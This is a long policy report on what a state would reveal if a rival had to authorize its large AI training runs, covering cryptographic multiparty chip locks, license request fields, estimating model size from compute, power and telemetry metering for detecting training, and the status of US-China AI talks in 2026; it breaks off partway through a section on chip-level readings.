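# What a state reveals when a rival must authorize its AI training runs

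## How would a rival state authorize a training run, and what information would pass to it?

Under some proposals for restraining advanced AI, a company could start training a very large model only after the government of a rival country had agreed. The company's own state is the requesting state, and the rival is the authorizing state. The obvious pair is the United States and China, and under a mutual arrangement each would fill both roles. No government has accepted such an arrangement. One difficulty is that the authorizing state can't sensibly approve a project without learning about it, and anything it learns is information about its main competitor.

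### Training runs and their size

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. To train it, the developer passes data through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A training run is one such computation, usually on thousands of specialized chips that work together for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the finished model, in which the chips compute answers to users' questions while the weights stay fixed.

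*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a survey of how governments might use computing hardware to steer AI, describes training as the most compute-intensive part of developing a model. The same chips can also be used for inference (running a model), so a license for training needs some way to tell the two apart. The distinction blurs in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Much of the work can go into generating those attempts, which is technically inference, so an agreement would have to say whether it counts as training.

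The usual measure of a run's size is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on real numbers as computers represent them. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and the run achieves 40% of that because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second, or about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 days. The total is a crude guide to what the model will be able to do, because a developer with better algorithms or data gets more out of the same amount of arithmetic. But two governments could write a FLOP total into an agreement and try to check it.

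That is largely why people who think about enforcement are interested in hardware. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues point out that a few firms dominate key steps in making them, that large clusters use enough power to be noticeable, and that an owner can deny a user access to them.

### Multiparty control

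The lock in these proposals relies on digital signatures. A signer has two mathematically linked keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anyone may have. Software combines the private key with a document to produce a short string called a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the document. The check fails if even one character of the document changes, and nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key. A chip that stores two governments' public keys could therefore check, without contacting either government, that both had approved a job. A valid signature doesn't show that the document is true, so two governments may sign a statement that a run will train a weather model when it will actually train something else.

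Sastry and colleagues list multiparty control among possible enforcement mechanisms. Chips would process a workload (a program and the job it is to do) only after every designated party had signed it, so each party would hold a veto. They cite as a precedent the permissive action link, a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed without the right code.

The comparison with permissive action links is apt as engineering but weaker politically. The government that owns a nuclear weapon keeps the codes and already knows what the weapon is and where it is, so it can use the lock without briefing an adversary. The key-holders for a warhead also decide only whether to use a finished device, while those for a training run decide whether someone may make a system whose abilities even its developer can only partly predict.

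The 2024 paper acknowledges that parties with a veto must know enough about a run to use the veto well, and that the details of the run may be sensitive. It also lists leakage of strategic and commercial information among the general risks of governing computing power. Its authors say they disagree about which of the paper's mechanisms would be desirable at all, so the veto should be read as an option they described rather than a joint recommendation.

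Information about a training run has to pass to the authorizing state because a government wants grounds for saying yes or no, and how much has to pass depends on what grounds it wants. The cryptography would work without this information. A signer usually signs a document's fingerprint, a short string computed from the text, and nobody can feasibly work back from the fingerprint to an unknown original. The authorizing state could sign the fingerprint of a training program without seeing the program, and the chips would accept the signature, but the state wouldn't know what it had approved.

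### One authorization from request to expiry

Nobody has built this system, so the sequence below sketches what multiparty control would need in practice, using the 90-day run from above. It assumes that the two sides have already agreed which chips the scheme covers, since a developer with unlisted chips could ignore the lock. The survey by Sastry and colleagues separately lists an international registry of AI chips, which would give the authorizing state a standing inventory before anyone requested a training run.

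The developer first prepares a license request, and its government forwards it to the rival state. A minimal request would include the planned total computation (3.1 × 10^25 FLOP), the number and type of chips, the data center, the start date, the expected length and some account of the run's purpose. The authorizing state might also ask for evidence of safety precautions. The rival receives all of this before the run begins.

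The authorizing state then decides whether to approve the run. If its officials think the request lacks detail, they ask questions, such as why the run is at this site or why it needs twice as much computation as the last one. The answers give them information that the request form did not require. A pointed question also shows the requesting state what its rival worries about or already knows from other sources.

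If the authorizing state approves the run, it signs a license and sends it to the requesting state, which adds its own signature. The two states could sign the exact program, which ties their approval closely to what the chips will do. But engineers change code during a long run to fix faults or restart after a failure, and each change would need new signatures and perhaps a new explanation. The states could instead sign an allowance for specific chips to perform a set number of operations before a set date. The developer then wouldn't have to reveal the program, but the lock would enforce only the quantity of computation, and the authorizing state would have to trust the developer about its purpose. Either way, the license reveals little that wasn't already in the request, except that the requesting state still wants to go ahead.

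Once the run starts, the chips or the data center's electrical equipment produce a metering record, a log of how much computation or electricity the chips used and when. The authorizing state would receive this record at agreed intervals, or perhaps only a notice that use had stayed within the license. With the full record, it can compare the plan with the run's actual start, interruptions and pace.

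When the license runs out, the chips stop unless they receive a new one. If each license covers 10^25 FLOP, it lasts about 29 days at the pace of the example, so the whole run needs four licenses. Even without metering data, the authorizing state could divide the allowance by the time between renewals to get the cluster's average speed. If the developer never sought a renewal, that would hint that it had finished early or given up. Short licenses also give the authorizing state repeated chances to stop a run after its rival has put months of work into it, while long ones leave it with little control after the first signature. Negotiators worried about disclosure would therefore favor longer licenses than those worried about enforcement.

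### A discretionary veto and a rule-based license

How much information passes at each step depends above all on how the authorizing state makes its decision. With a discretionary veto, it judges each run case by case and may refuse for any reason, including ones unrelated to safety. Almost any fact about a run could bear on that judgment, so there is no natural limit to what the authorizing state might ask. The requesting state also has a motive to volunteer more than the form requires, because a sparse application is easy to refuse. Delay hurts only the requesting state. In the example, a month of further questions leaves its 10,000 expensive chips idle, or doing less valuable work, while a competitor carries on.

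With a rule-based license, the two states negotiate the conditions once, in advance. They might agree that a run qualifies if its total compute stays under a ceiling, its chips are on the registry and the developer has completed certain tests. Any request that meets the conditions gets a license automatically. The authorizing state needs to know only that a few statements about the run are true, so it doesn't have to understand the run itself. Cryptographic tools can help verify those statements. They include attestation (signed records that hardware produces of what it is or has run) and zero-knowledge proofs (which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else).

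Rules are probably better than discretion for protecting secrecy, but they have drawbacks as a means of control. A fixed ceiling in FLOP becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve, and it misses small specialized models with dangerous abilities. Sastry and colleagues list both problems among the limits of governing AI through computing power. Rules also catch only the dangers that the negotiators thought of, so a state that fears unforeseen dangers will want to keep its discretion and the right to ask questions that comes with it.

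If the chips need a signature from a key that the authorizing state holds, that state can always refuse to sign, even when a treaty makes approval automatic. To make the rule binding, the key would have to be held in equipment or by an institution that both states trusted and neither could overrule alone. A treaty could also require automatic approval below a size threshold and allow case-by-case judgment above it. This would reduce paperwork, but the most searching questions would be about the largest runs, which are likely to be the ones a state most wants to keep secret.

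### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

China and the United States have agreed to something much more modest than authorizing each other's training runs. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that the two governments had held a first dialogue on AI within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The next day, after a summit in Washington between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both official texts, which differ slightly on the date of the next exchange. The White House promised it "by November 2026" and the Chinese side "in November 2026". Neither quoted passage mentions approving, limiting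 or inspecting training runs.

The November agenda, as far as officials described it, didn't include them either. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the same day that there had been technical-level conversations but nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

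Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the talks contained that understanding ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An oral understanding with no stated means of monitoring falls far short of an arrangement that lets each state lock the other's chips.

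It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed a session for the 27th. In December, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* cited South China Morning Post reporting that the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism was unclear, and that Bessent and his counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the issue in Shenzhen. Public accounts up to then give no sign that the two governments have discussed how to verify training runs.

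The closest thing to one state licensing another's computing power is the US licenses that Chinese buyers need for advanced American chips, and that arrangement is one-sided. There seems to be little interest in a mutual version. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, answered recent calls for a slowdown with "Development is paramount". Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support.

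Even these limited contacts could give each side information about the other. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials have defended the talks partly because they give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing can presumably make the same calculation about Washington. Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst, told VOA that the durability of the incident channel would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A license request would disclose a state's plans, whereas the incident channel would report accidents after they happened.

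## What does one license request reveal about the model to be trained?

No government has published a form for asking a rival's permission to train a model, but some have written rules that require developers to report large training runs to their own regulators. An authorizing state would probably start with similar questions, and it could use the answers for purposes that a domestic regulator doesn't have.

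### What developers already have to report

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing that line, or of learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that developers should estimate the total compute before the main run starts, since they have to set chips aside in advance anyway. The notification is short. It gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how the developer arrived at the number, which may be off by 30%.

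Regulators can ask for much more. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must keep documentation on a model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption, and hand it over on request. The Act's detailed list, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XI*, also covers training time, the number of data points and how the developer obtained and selected them.

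Under the guidelines, a developer is also expected to submit more than the short form if it argues that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission expects benchmark results or forecasts of them, and strongly advises the developer to add any other information relevant to capability, such as the number of parameters (the model's weights), the training techniques and the tools the model is expected to use. A developer facing a rival's discretionary veto would be in much the same position, with more at stake.

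The American counterpart stalled after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also licenses chip exports, proposed it in September 2024. The proposed rule, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would have required companies to report every quarter any training run above 10^26 operations that they planned for the next six months, and any computing cluster above 10^20 operations per second. BIS would then have sent them questions about the planned training, the security around it, who held the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for harmful or faulty behavior. Companies would have had 30 days to answer.

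The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule rested on an October 2023 executive order that Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes as "now-repealed". In February 2026, a public tracker of federal rules still listed the rule as a proposal. The agency had already asked companies similar questions in a mandatory survey in January 2024, so the US government has seen at least one round of answers.

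Proposals for international agreements mostly focus on computation. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that custodians of large computing systems report their totals to a national agency and a new international one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) starts with the number and location of chips, then considers a registry of what the chips in each data center have been doing. A verifier could use the registry to check that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that several researchers prefer regulating compute to regulating parameter count because compute is easier for outsiders to monitor.

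*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to proposing a licensing scheme. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. A coalition's authorities would grant the approval, and the United States and China would be the first members of the coalition's governing council. The paper acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information, but its limits are so low that approval requests would reveal little about the most advanced work, at least at first. It estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so every run that needed approval would be smaller than runs developers finished long ago. The rest of this report is about a scheme that would let the largest runs continue,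 under which requests would reveal far more.

Its request form would plausibly have eight fields.

| Field | Closest existing or proposed requirement | What the authorizing state learns directly |
|---|---|---|
| Total computation | EU notification; US reporting threshold | Scale of the project |
| Type and number of chips | Chip counts in verification proposals | Hardware generation and money committed |
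| Site | Cluster locations under the 2023 US order | Where the chips and probably the weights will be |
| Start date and length | US six-month outlook; EU training time | Earliest date for a finished model |
| Developer | Every rule above | Which company has the state's backing |
| Purpose | US questions on planned activities | Intended use, if the answer is honest |
| Type of data | EU documentation | Subjects in which the model may specialize |
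| Safety tests | US red-team questions; EU model evaluations | Dangerous abilities the developer has found or expects |

Export license applications for advanced American chips ask some comparable questions about who will use the chips and for what.

### A hypothetical request, worked through

Suppose, purely as a hypothetical, that a developer asks to run 100,000 chips for 100 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, and the developer expects to achieve 40% of that. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is

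100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

This is about 35 times the EU's threshold and 3.5 times the one in the US proposal.

An analyst can estimate the data center's power use from the number and type of chips. The chip in the example is close to Nvidia's widely used H100, whose peak the European Commission's guidelines put at 989 trillion operations per second, just under 10^15. If each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, the data center needs about 140 megawatts and uses about 336 gigawatt-hours over 2,400 hours. A different cooling system or a newer chip would change these figures, but an analyst who knew the chip type could correct for most of the difference.

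Cost is harder to estimate. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the chips alone would cost about $3.1 billion, but the developer will also use them for other work. If they last four years, 100 days is about a fifteenth of their life, or $210 million, and electricity at an assumed $70 per megawatt-hour adds $24 million. Renting them instead at an assumed $2 per chip-hour would cost $480 million. As a rough check, the European Commission has cited an estimate that a 10^25 FLOP model costs tens of millions of euros to train, and multiplying that by 35 gives several hundred million or more. The authorizing state can therefore estimate that the run's computing costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but it doesn't learn what the developer spent on staff, data or failed experiments.

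The next step is from the amount of arithmetic to the model. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in training, a standard model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust its weights. With N parameters and D tokens, the total is therefore

C ≈ 6ND.

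That is one equation with two unknowns. To solve it, the analyst needs a guess about how the developer divided the computation between a larger model and more text. A common guess is 20 tokens per parameter, which comes from work by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022 on how to get the best model from a fixed amount of compute. Substituting D = 20N gives

C ≈ 120N², so N ≈ √(3.5 × 10^26 / 120) ≈ 1.7 × 10^12.

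The model would have about 1.7 trillion parameters, and its training text would run to about 34 trillion tokens.

Blurring the compute figure would hide very little about the model's size, because the size estimate depends on the square root of compute. The developer would probably pad its request, because a run that used up its allowance early would stop. But if the true total were 30% smaller, at 2.4 × 10^26, the same method would still give 1.4 trillion parameters. If the form gave only a range of 10^26 to 10^27, the estimate would run from 0.9 to 2.9 trillion, so a tenfold range in compute would become roughly a threefold range in size. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 20-to-1 guess and the formula.

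### Why the real model could be very different

Developers often train well past 20 tokens per parameter. Extra training improves a small model, and a small model costs less to run, so a company that expects many users may spend more on training to save money later. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of an unnamed language model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 tokens per parameter. An analyst who knew only its training compute, 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and assumed 20 tokens per parameter would have guessed about 33 billion parameters, 55 times the actual number.

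The guidelines list compute and size for seven language models. The 20-to-1 rule overstates the size of every one, by factors from about 7 to 74. Errors this large probably don't carry over to the biggest runs, because the Commission chose models with roughly a billion parameters, and developers have the most reason to overtrain small models. A smaller departure from the rule would still matter. At 200 tokens per parameter, the hypothetical request would correspond to a model with 540 billion parameters trained on 107 trillion tokens.

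Sparse models, also called "mixture of experts" models, break the link in another way. Only some of their weights process any one token, and the N in the formula counts only those. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. From those figures, the rule would predict around 180 billion and 200 billion parameters. DeepSeek reports that its model has 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active on each token. OpenAI's has about 117 billion, with about 5 billion active. For DeepSeek's model, the rule's estimate is too low for the total and too high for the active parameters. The two runs were nearly equal in size, yet one model has almost six times as many weights as the other. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the EU's Joint Research Centre,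 also lists complex architectures among the difficulties of estimating training compute.

The estimate of the model's size also depends on what the compute total includes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that treaty proposals differ on whether to count only pre-training, the initial pass through a large body of text, or also the later stages that refine the model. Reinforcement learning is one of those later stages. If half of the hypothetical 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP went to reinforcement learning, the pre-training share would imply a model of 1.2 trillion parameters rather than 1.7 trillion. The smaller model might well be better at mathematics or programming, where a program can score its attempts automatically.

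Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 training examples and keeps the best 10 must count the computation used to generate all 100 toward the model's total, unless it makes the examples public. But it need not count exploratory experiments, or the training of a larger "parent" model that the new model is trained to imitate (distillation). So a request for a modest amount of computation might describe a very capable model, because an earlier run had already done the computationally heavy work. An authorizing state that copied the EU's definition would have to ask about that earlier run, since the total wouldn't include it.

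A newer and better model need not come from a larger training run. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the computing behind AI models, concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI had shifted effort from pre-training toward later training on a smaller model. This is an estimate, because OpenAI has not published either total, and Epoch did not expect the pattern to last into GPT-6. A government that judged the two models by the FLOP on their license requests would probably have expected GPT-4.5 to be the better one.

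Better algorithms cause a similar problem over longer periods. Scher and colleagues stress that the capability of models trained with a given amount of compute rises quickly. An analyst therefore can't match a FLOP total to a fixed level of capability. If the requesting state's developers have found methods that need a third of the usual computation, they can use 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model that would take others about 10^27. The analyst couldn't tell this from the request. The developers may even have found these methods through the small experiments that don't count toward the total.

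The compute figure is still informative. Sastry and colleagues say that the general performance of large models predictably improves with more compute, and they list estimating what different actors can build from public information about their compute as a policy tool. A developer that requests 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP is very unlikely to be working on something minor. The authorizing state can also limit the plausible combinations of model size and training data, since active parameters multiplied by tokens can't come to much more than 5.8 × 10^25 in a conventional run of that size. But it can't infer a benchmark score or a list of dangerous abilities from this with any confidence. A series of requests would give it more to calibrate against.

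### The fields that give most away

The authorizing state can learn some of the most useful facts by combining fields. Even if the hypothetical form has no field for utilization, the state can calculate it by dividing the total computation by what the chips could do at full speed for 100 days, which gives 40%. Utilization is a measure of engineering skill because keeping 100,000 chips busy is difficult. A developer that planned on 55% would reveal that its networking and software were unusually good. To prevent the calculation, the form would have to leave out the total computation, the number or type of chips, or the length of the run.

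If the request gives either the number of parameters or the number of tokens, the analyst can calculate the other from the compute using C ≈ 6ND, and no longer has to guess 20 tokens per parameter. For a sparse model, N counts only the active parameters. EU documentation covers the number of data points as well as the compute, so a regulator in Brussels who has both can estimate how large a model is to run, which directly affects the cost of serving it. A requesting state should probably resist adding either number to the form, since neither is needed to check a ceiling on computation.

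Leaving out the developer's name would achieve much less. BIS estimated in 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its proposed thresholds. With so few candidates, the site and the number of chips would usually identify the company anyway.

Purpose and data type can reveal more about strategy than any quantity on the form. The 2023 executive order behind the US proposal set a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than the general one. A request for a run of 10^24 FLOP on such data would not stand out for its size, but a rival would learn from it that the state was backing serious work in biology. Vague answers would reveal much less, because a description like "general-purpose language model" may be true and still cover nearly everything the authorizing state wants to know about.

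The safety and security fields are the most dangerous to share. A developer's own government has good reason to ask how the company protects its weights and whether testers got the model to help with biological weapons or find flaws in software. A rival could use the first answer to plan a theft and the second to learn what the stolen model could do. Before the run starts, the developer can only forecast the new model's test results, but it may well support the forecast with real results from its predecessor. The authorizing state may therefore have the strongest safety case for seeing the information that is most dangerous for the requesting state to share. Domestic rules avoid this problem because the information stays within one country's legal system. The US proposal described the data as "extremely sensitive" and provided for its confidentiality under the Defense Production Act, and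 the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets when it publishes its list of systemic-risk models. A company whose secrets leaked from a rival's ministry would have no comparable protection.

Developers are reluctant to publish even the total compute used in training. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. Scher and colleagues found that public data supported confident estimates for only some of the notable models they compared. Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to withhold the total. It helps competitors estimate what a model cost and, combined with the model's size, gives them a sense of the developer's margins.

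The FLOP figure also becomes more useful after the model is released. Before release, the authorizing state can only estimate capability from compute, with the errors described above. Once the model is on sale, anyone can test it, and analysts can compare its measured performance with the FLOP on the old request to estimate how efficient the developer's methods are. If the model performs much better than others trained with similar compute, competitors learn that a better method exists and is worth looking for, even if the request revealed nothing about the method itself.

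## What do metering records and power measurements add?

A metering record shows what a developer's chips did, not just what the developer's license request said it planned to do. The hypothetical developer that asked for 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP over 100 days may have padded its request, but a meter would measure its actual use. What else the authorizing state could learn depends on what the meter measures, how close it is to the chips and how often it takes a reading.

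### What a meter can measure

Cloud companies already meter the computing they sell. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines how regulators could use these records without seeing a customer's code or data. The simplest record is the bill, which shows how many chips a customer had and for how long, and so puts an upper limit on the computation. Counters inside the chips give a closer figure because they record the instructions the chips executed, but they also count work that adds nothing to the finished model, such as steps a developer repeats after a fault.

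Chips produce other readings for maintenance, called telemetry, such as power draw, temperature, clock speed and memory in use. A separate electricity meter can go on the cable that feeds one chip, on a rack of servers or at the point where power enters the building. A meter at the building measures only the total used by the chips, the cooling and everything else.

Operators can also record network traffic. According to Heim and colleagues, traffic between machines shows which ones are working on the same job, and its pattern varies with how the developer divides the work among them. They also expect the machines to exchange little data with the outside world during a large training run.

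Traffic might reveal a model's size more directly than any other record, although Heim and colleagues ran no experiment on this. Developers commonly keep several copies of a model on different groups of chips. After each training step, the groups exchange the adjustments they have calculated for the weights. The model in the hypothetical run has an estimated 1.7 trillion weights, so at two bytes per adjustment, each copy would have about 3.4 terabytes to share at every step. This volume grows in proportion to the number of weights, so an analyst with precise traffic data might be able to estimate the model's size without guessing the ratio of text to weights.

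The measurements that the authorizing state has most reason to trust are also the hardest for the requesting state to limit. The authorizing state may not trust readings from the chips, because they pass through software that its rival controls. It could insist on its own meter outside the chips, but it would then have equipment in its rival's data center and would receive every raw reading, unless the two states had agreed on a way to coarsen the data first.

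### The 100-day run in four records

The same electricity meter can produce records that disclose very different amounts, depending on how often it stores a reading.

| Record | Readings in 100 days | Shortest event an analyst could see |
|---|---|---|
| One total | 1 | None |
| Daily totals | 100 | A bad day |
| Readings twice a second | 17 million | One step of training |
| Readings 10 million times a second | 86 trillion | Phases within a step |

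If the single total is a count of operations, the authorizing state learns how much of the allowance the developer used. It can also calculate the developer's actual utilization, which the developer had forecast at 40%.

Total electricity use is harder to interpret. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much energy Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, needs for each operation. The figure varied about 25-fold, mainly with the number format, which sets how many bits the chip uses for each number. Within one common 16-bit format, it still varied twofold, mostly because some numbers make more transistors switch than others.

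The hypothetical run's 336 gigawatt-hours come to about 3.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, including cooling. If the true figure could lie anywhere in a twofold range around that, the same electricity could have powered any run from about 2.5 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Ordinary training probably varies less, since the operations that used the least energy in the experiment were multiplications of zeros. But Kimpson and colleagues tested chips one at a time, and a whole building would add uncertainty about cooling and idle equipment. Either way, an authorizing state that already had the request would learn little from one electricity total.

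Even daily totals would show when the run started, stopped for interruptions and ended, and whether the whole cluster was working from the first day. At the planned pace, the run would use about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP and 3.4 gigawatt-hours a day. If the daily totals fell to 60% of those levels on day 80 and stayed there, the developer might have moved from pre-training to reinforcement learning, which can leave chips less busy while the model generates its attempts. It might also have lost part of the cluster or lent chips to another project. An analyst couldn't tell which from the totals alone, but would know to ask about the drop. These inferences haven't been tested, because the experiments on power and telemetry have used much finer readings.

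The authorizing state would probably also want records from unlicensed chips, to check that nobody was using them for an undeclared run. Many of those chips would be serving customers. Heim and colleagues point out that the amount of inference computation is correlated with how many copies of a model are running and how fast they run. Daily totals from a data center serving customers could therefore show whether demand for a company's products was growing. According to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026), the largest cloud companies rarely disclose their facilities' loads because they consider this information commercially sensitive.

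### The rhythm of training

With readings twice a second, an analyst can start to see the training process itself. At each step, the chips divide up a batch of text, often millions of tokens, and each works out how its share should change the weights. The chips then exchange their results, update the weights and start the next batch. They draw more power while they compute than while they exchange data. Thousands of chips do this at the same time, so the power draw of the whole building rises and falls with each step, roughly once a second.

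Inference has no such regular pattern, because users' requests arrive at different times and the mix of requests the chips are processing keeps changing. According to Vercellino and colleagues, Patel and colleagues found that the simultaneous peaks of training in cloud data centers left only about 3% of the rated power unused, compared with about 21% for inference.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter at the building could detect the rhythm. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated five-minute recordings, 200 with a large training run and 200 with inference in its place. Both sets included several smaller training jobs in the background. The simulations assumed, based on earlier research, that computing fills 55–80% of each step and that power falls by about 30% during the exchange.

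The rhythm of a real training run varies because every chip has to wait for the slowest one, and chips overheat or develop faults. A test that looked for a rhythm at one fixed frequency detected 98% of the runs when the simulated rhythm was steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a method from sonar that follows a tone as its pitch changes. It detected at least 96% of the training runs that nobody had tried to disguise, and misclassified 1% of the inference recordings as training.

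Detection depended heavily on how the meter took its readings. At two readings a second, detection worked almost every time. At one reading a second it caught only 33% of runs, and at one reading every two seconds it did no better than chance. An analyst needs about two readings per cycle to see that power is rising and falling. When each reading was an average over a full second, detection fell to 32% even with 20 readings a second, because each average covered about one whole cycle and the highs and lows cancelled out. Two readings a second is borderline, and it worked partly because the simulated meter had no filter to remove fast variation. With a sharp filter, the meter would need about 3.4 readings a second.

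The main limitation is that all of this is simulated. The training part of the simulation draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and didn't check it against real recordings. They also assumed that the building's electrical equipment passes the swings on to the meter unchanged. Vercellino and colleagues measured the power use of real servers ten times a second during training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and inference, but they also had to model the building.

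The method also detects any regular beat, including one produced by inference, for example when a company processes a large batch of requests offline. A 1% error rate for each five-minute recording would mean about three false alarms a day at a data center that was doing nothing wrong. Kimpson and colleagues combined evidence from many recordings, which reduced the false-alarm rate for a whole day to about 0.1%. The remaining errors would still matter for secrecy, because a state might have to reveal what its chips were really doing in order to clear itself of a false accusation.

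### What the rhythm might say about the model

The length of a training step depends on the size of the model and the batch, the chips, the network connecting them and how the developer divides the work. An analyst who had measured the length of the steps might therefore try to infer details of the model.

In the hypothetical run, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second. If each step takes one second, it uses 4 × 10^19 FLOP. For a single step with a batch of B tokens, the formula C ≈ 6ND becomes

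6NB ≈ 4 × 10^19.

The batch is about 3.9 million tokens if the model has 1.7 trillion parameters, and about 12 million if it has 540 billion. As with the compute total on the license request, the analyst has one equation and two unknowns. But this equation doesn't depend on the guess about total training text, so an analyst who knew a rival's usual batch size could use it to check the estimate of the model's size. A lasting change in the rhythm partway through the run could also mean that the developer had changed the batch, the hardware or the way it divided the work.

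All of this is conjecture. Kimpson and colleagues tried only to detect training, and they report no attempt to infer a model's size or batch size from facility power. A study by Latif and colleagues, cited by Vercellino and colleagues, offers some indirect support. It found that larger batches significantly changed the power use of servers with Nvidia H100 chips. But the study measured jobs whose details were already known, while an analyst would have to infer those details from power use, which several other factors also affect.

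The arithmetic also casts some doubt on whether the detection result applies to the largest runs. If the 1.7-trillion-parameter model used batches of 16 million tokens, each step would take about four seconds, or 0.25 cycles per second. Kimpson and colleagues searched only between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. They say a verifier could extend the search to slower rhythms, but this would require analyzing longer stretches of the recording.

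### Readings from individual chips

With measurements taken closer to the chips, an analyst can recognize training without relying on the rhythm. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine standard readings from Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. The dataset covered 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine chip models, in servers with up to eight chips. A program that learned from these recordings separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. Five-second recordings worked nearly as well as 30-second ones.

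At the same rate of one reading a second, the simulated building meter missed two thirds of the training runs. It did worse because it gave one reading for the whole building, while Rahman and Tajdari had nine for each chip. They could also use the level of each reading as well as its timing. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, and so about three times as much energy.

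Rahman and Tajdari assumed that hardware would stop the operator from falsifying the readings, and they didn't test clusters of thousands of chips. Their program also labeled about 3% of non-training work as training. In 2024, when similar programs were about 95% accurate, Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They also doubted that results from jobs researchers ran themselves would carry over to real data centers. Rahman and Tajdari's study covers more kinds of chip, but they still chose and ran the jobs themselves.

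In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided falsified readings by measuring the current with their own probe. They clamped it around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. Their main data set has 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data.

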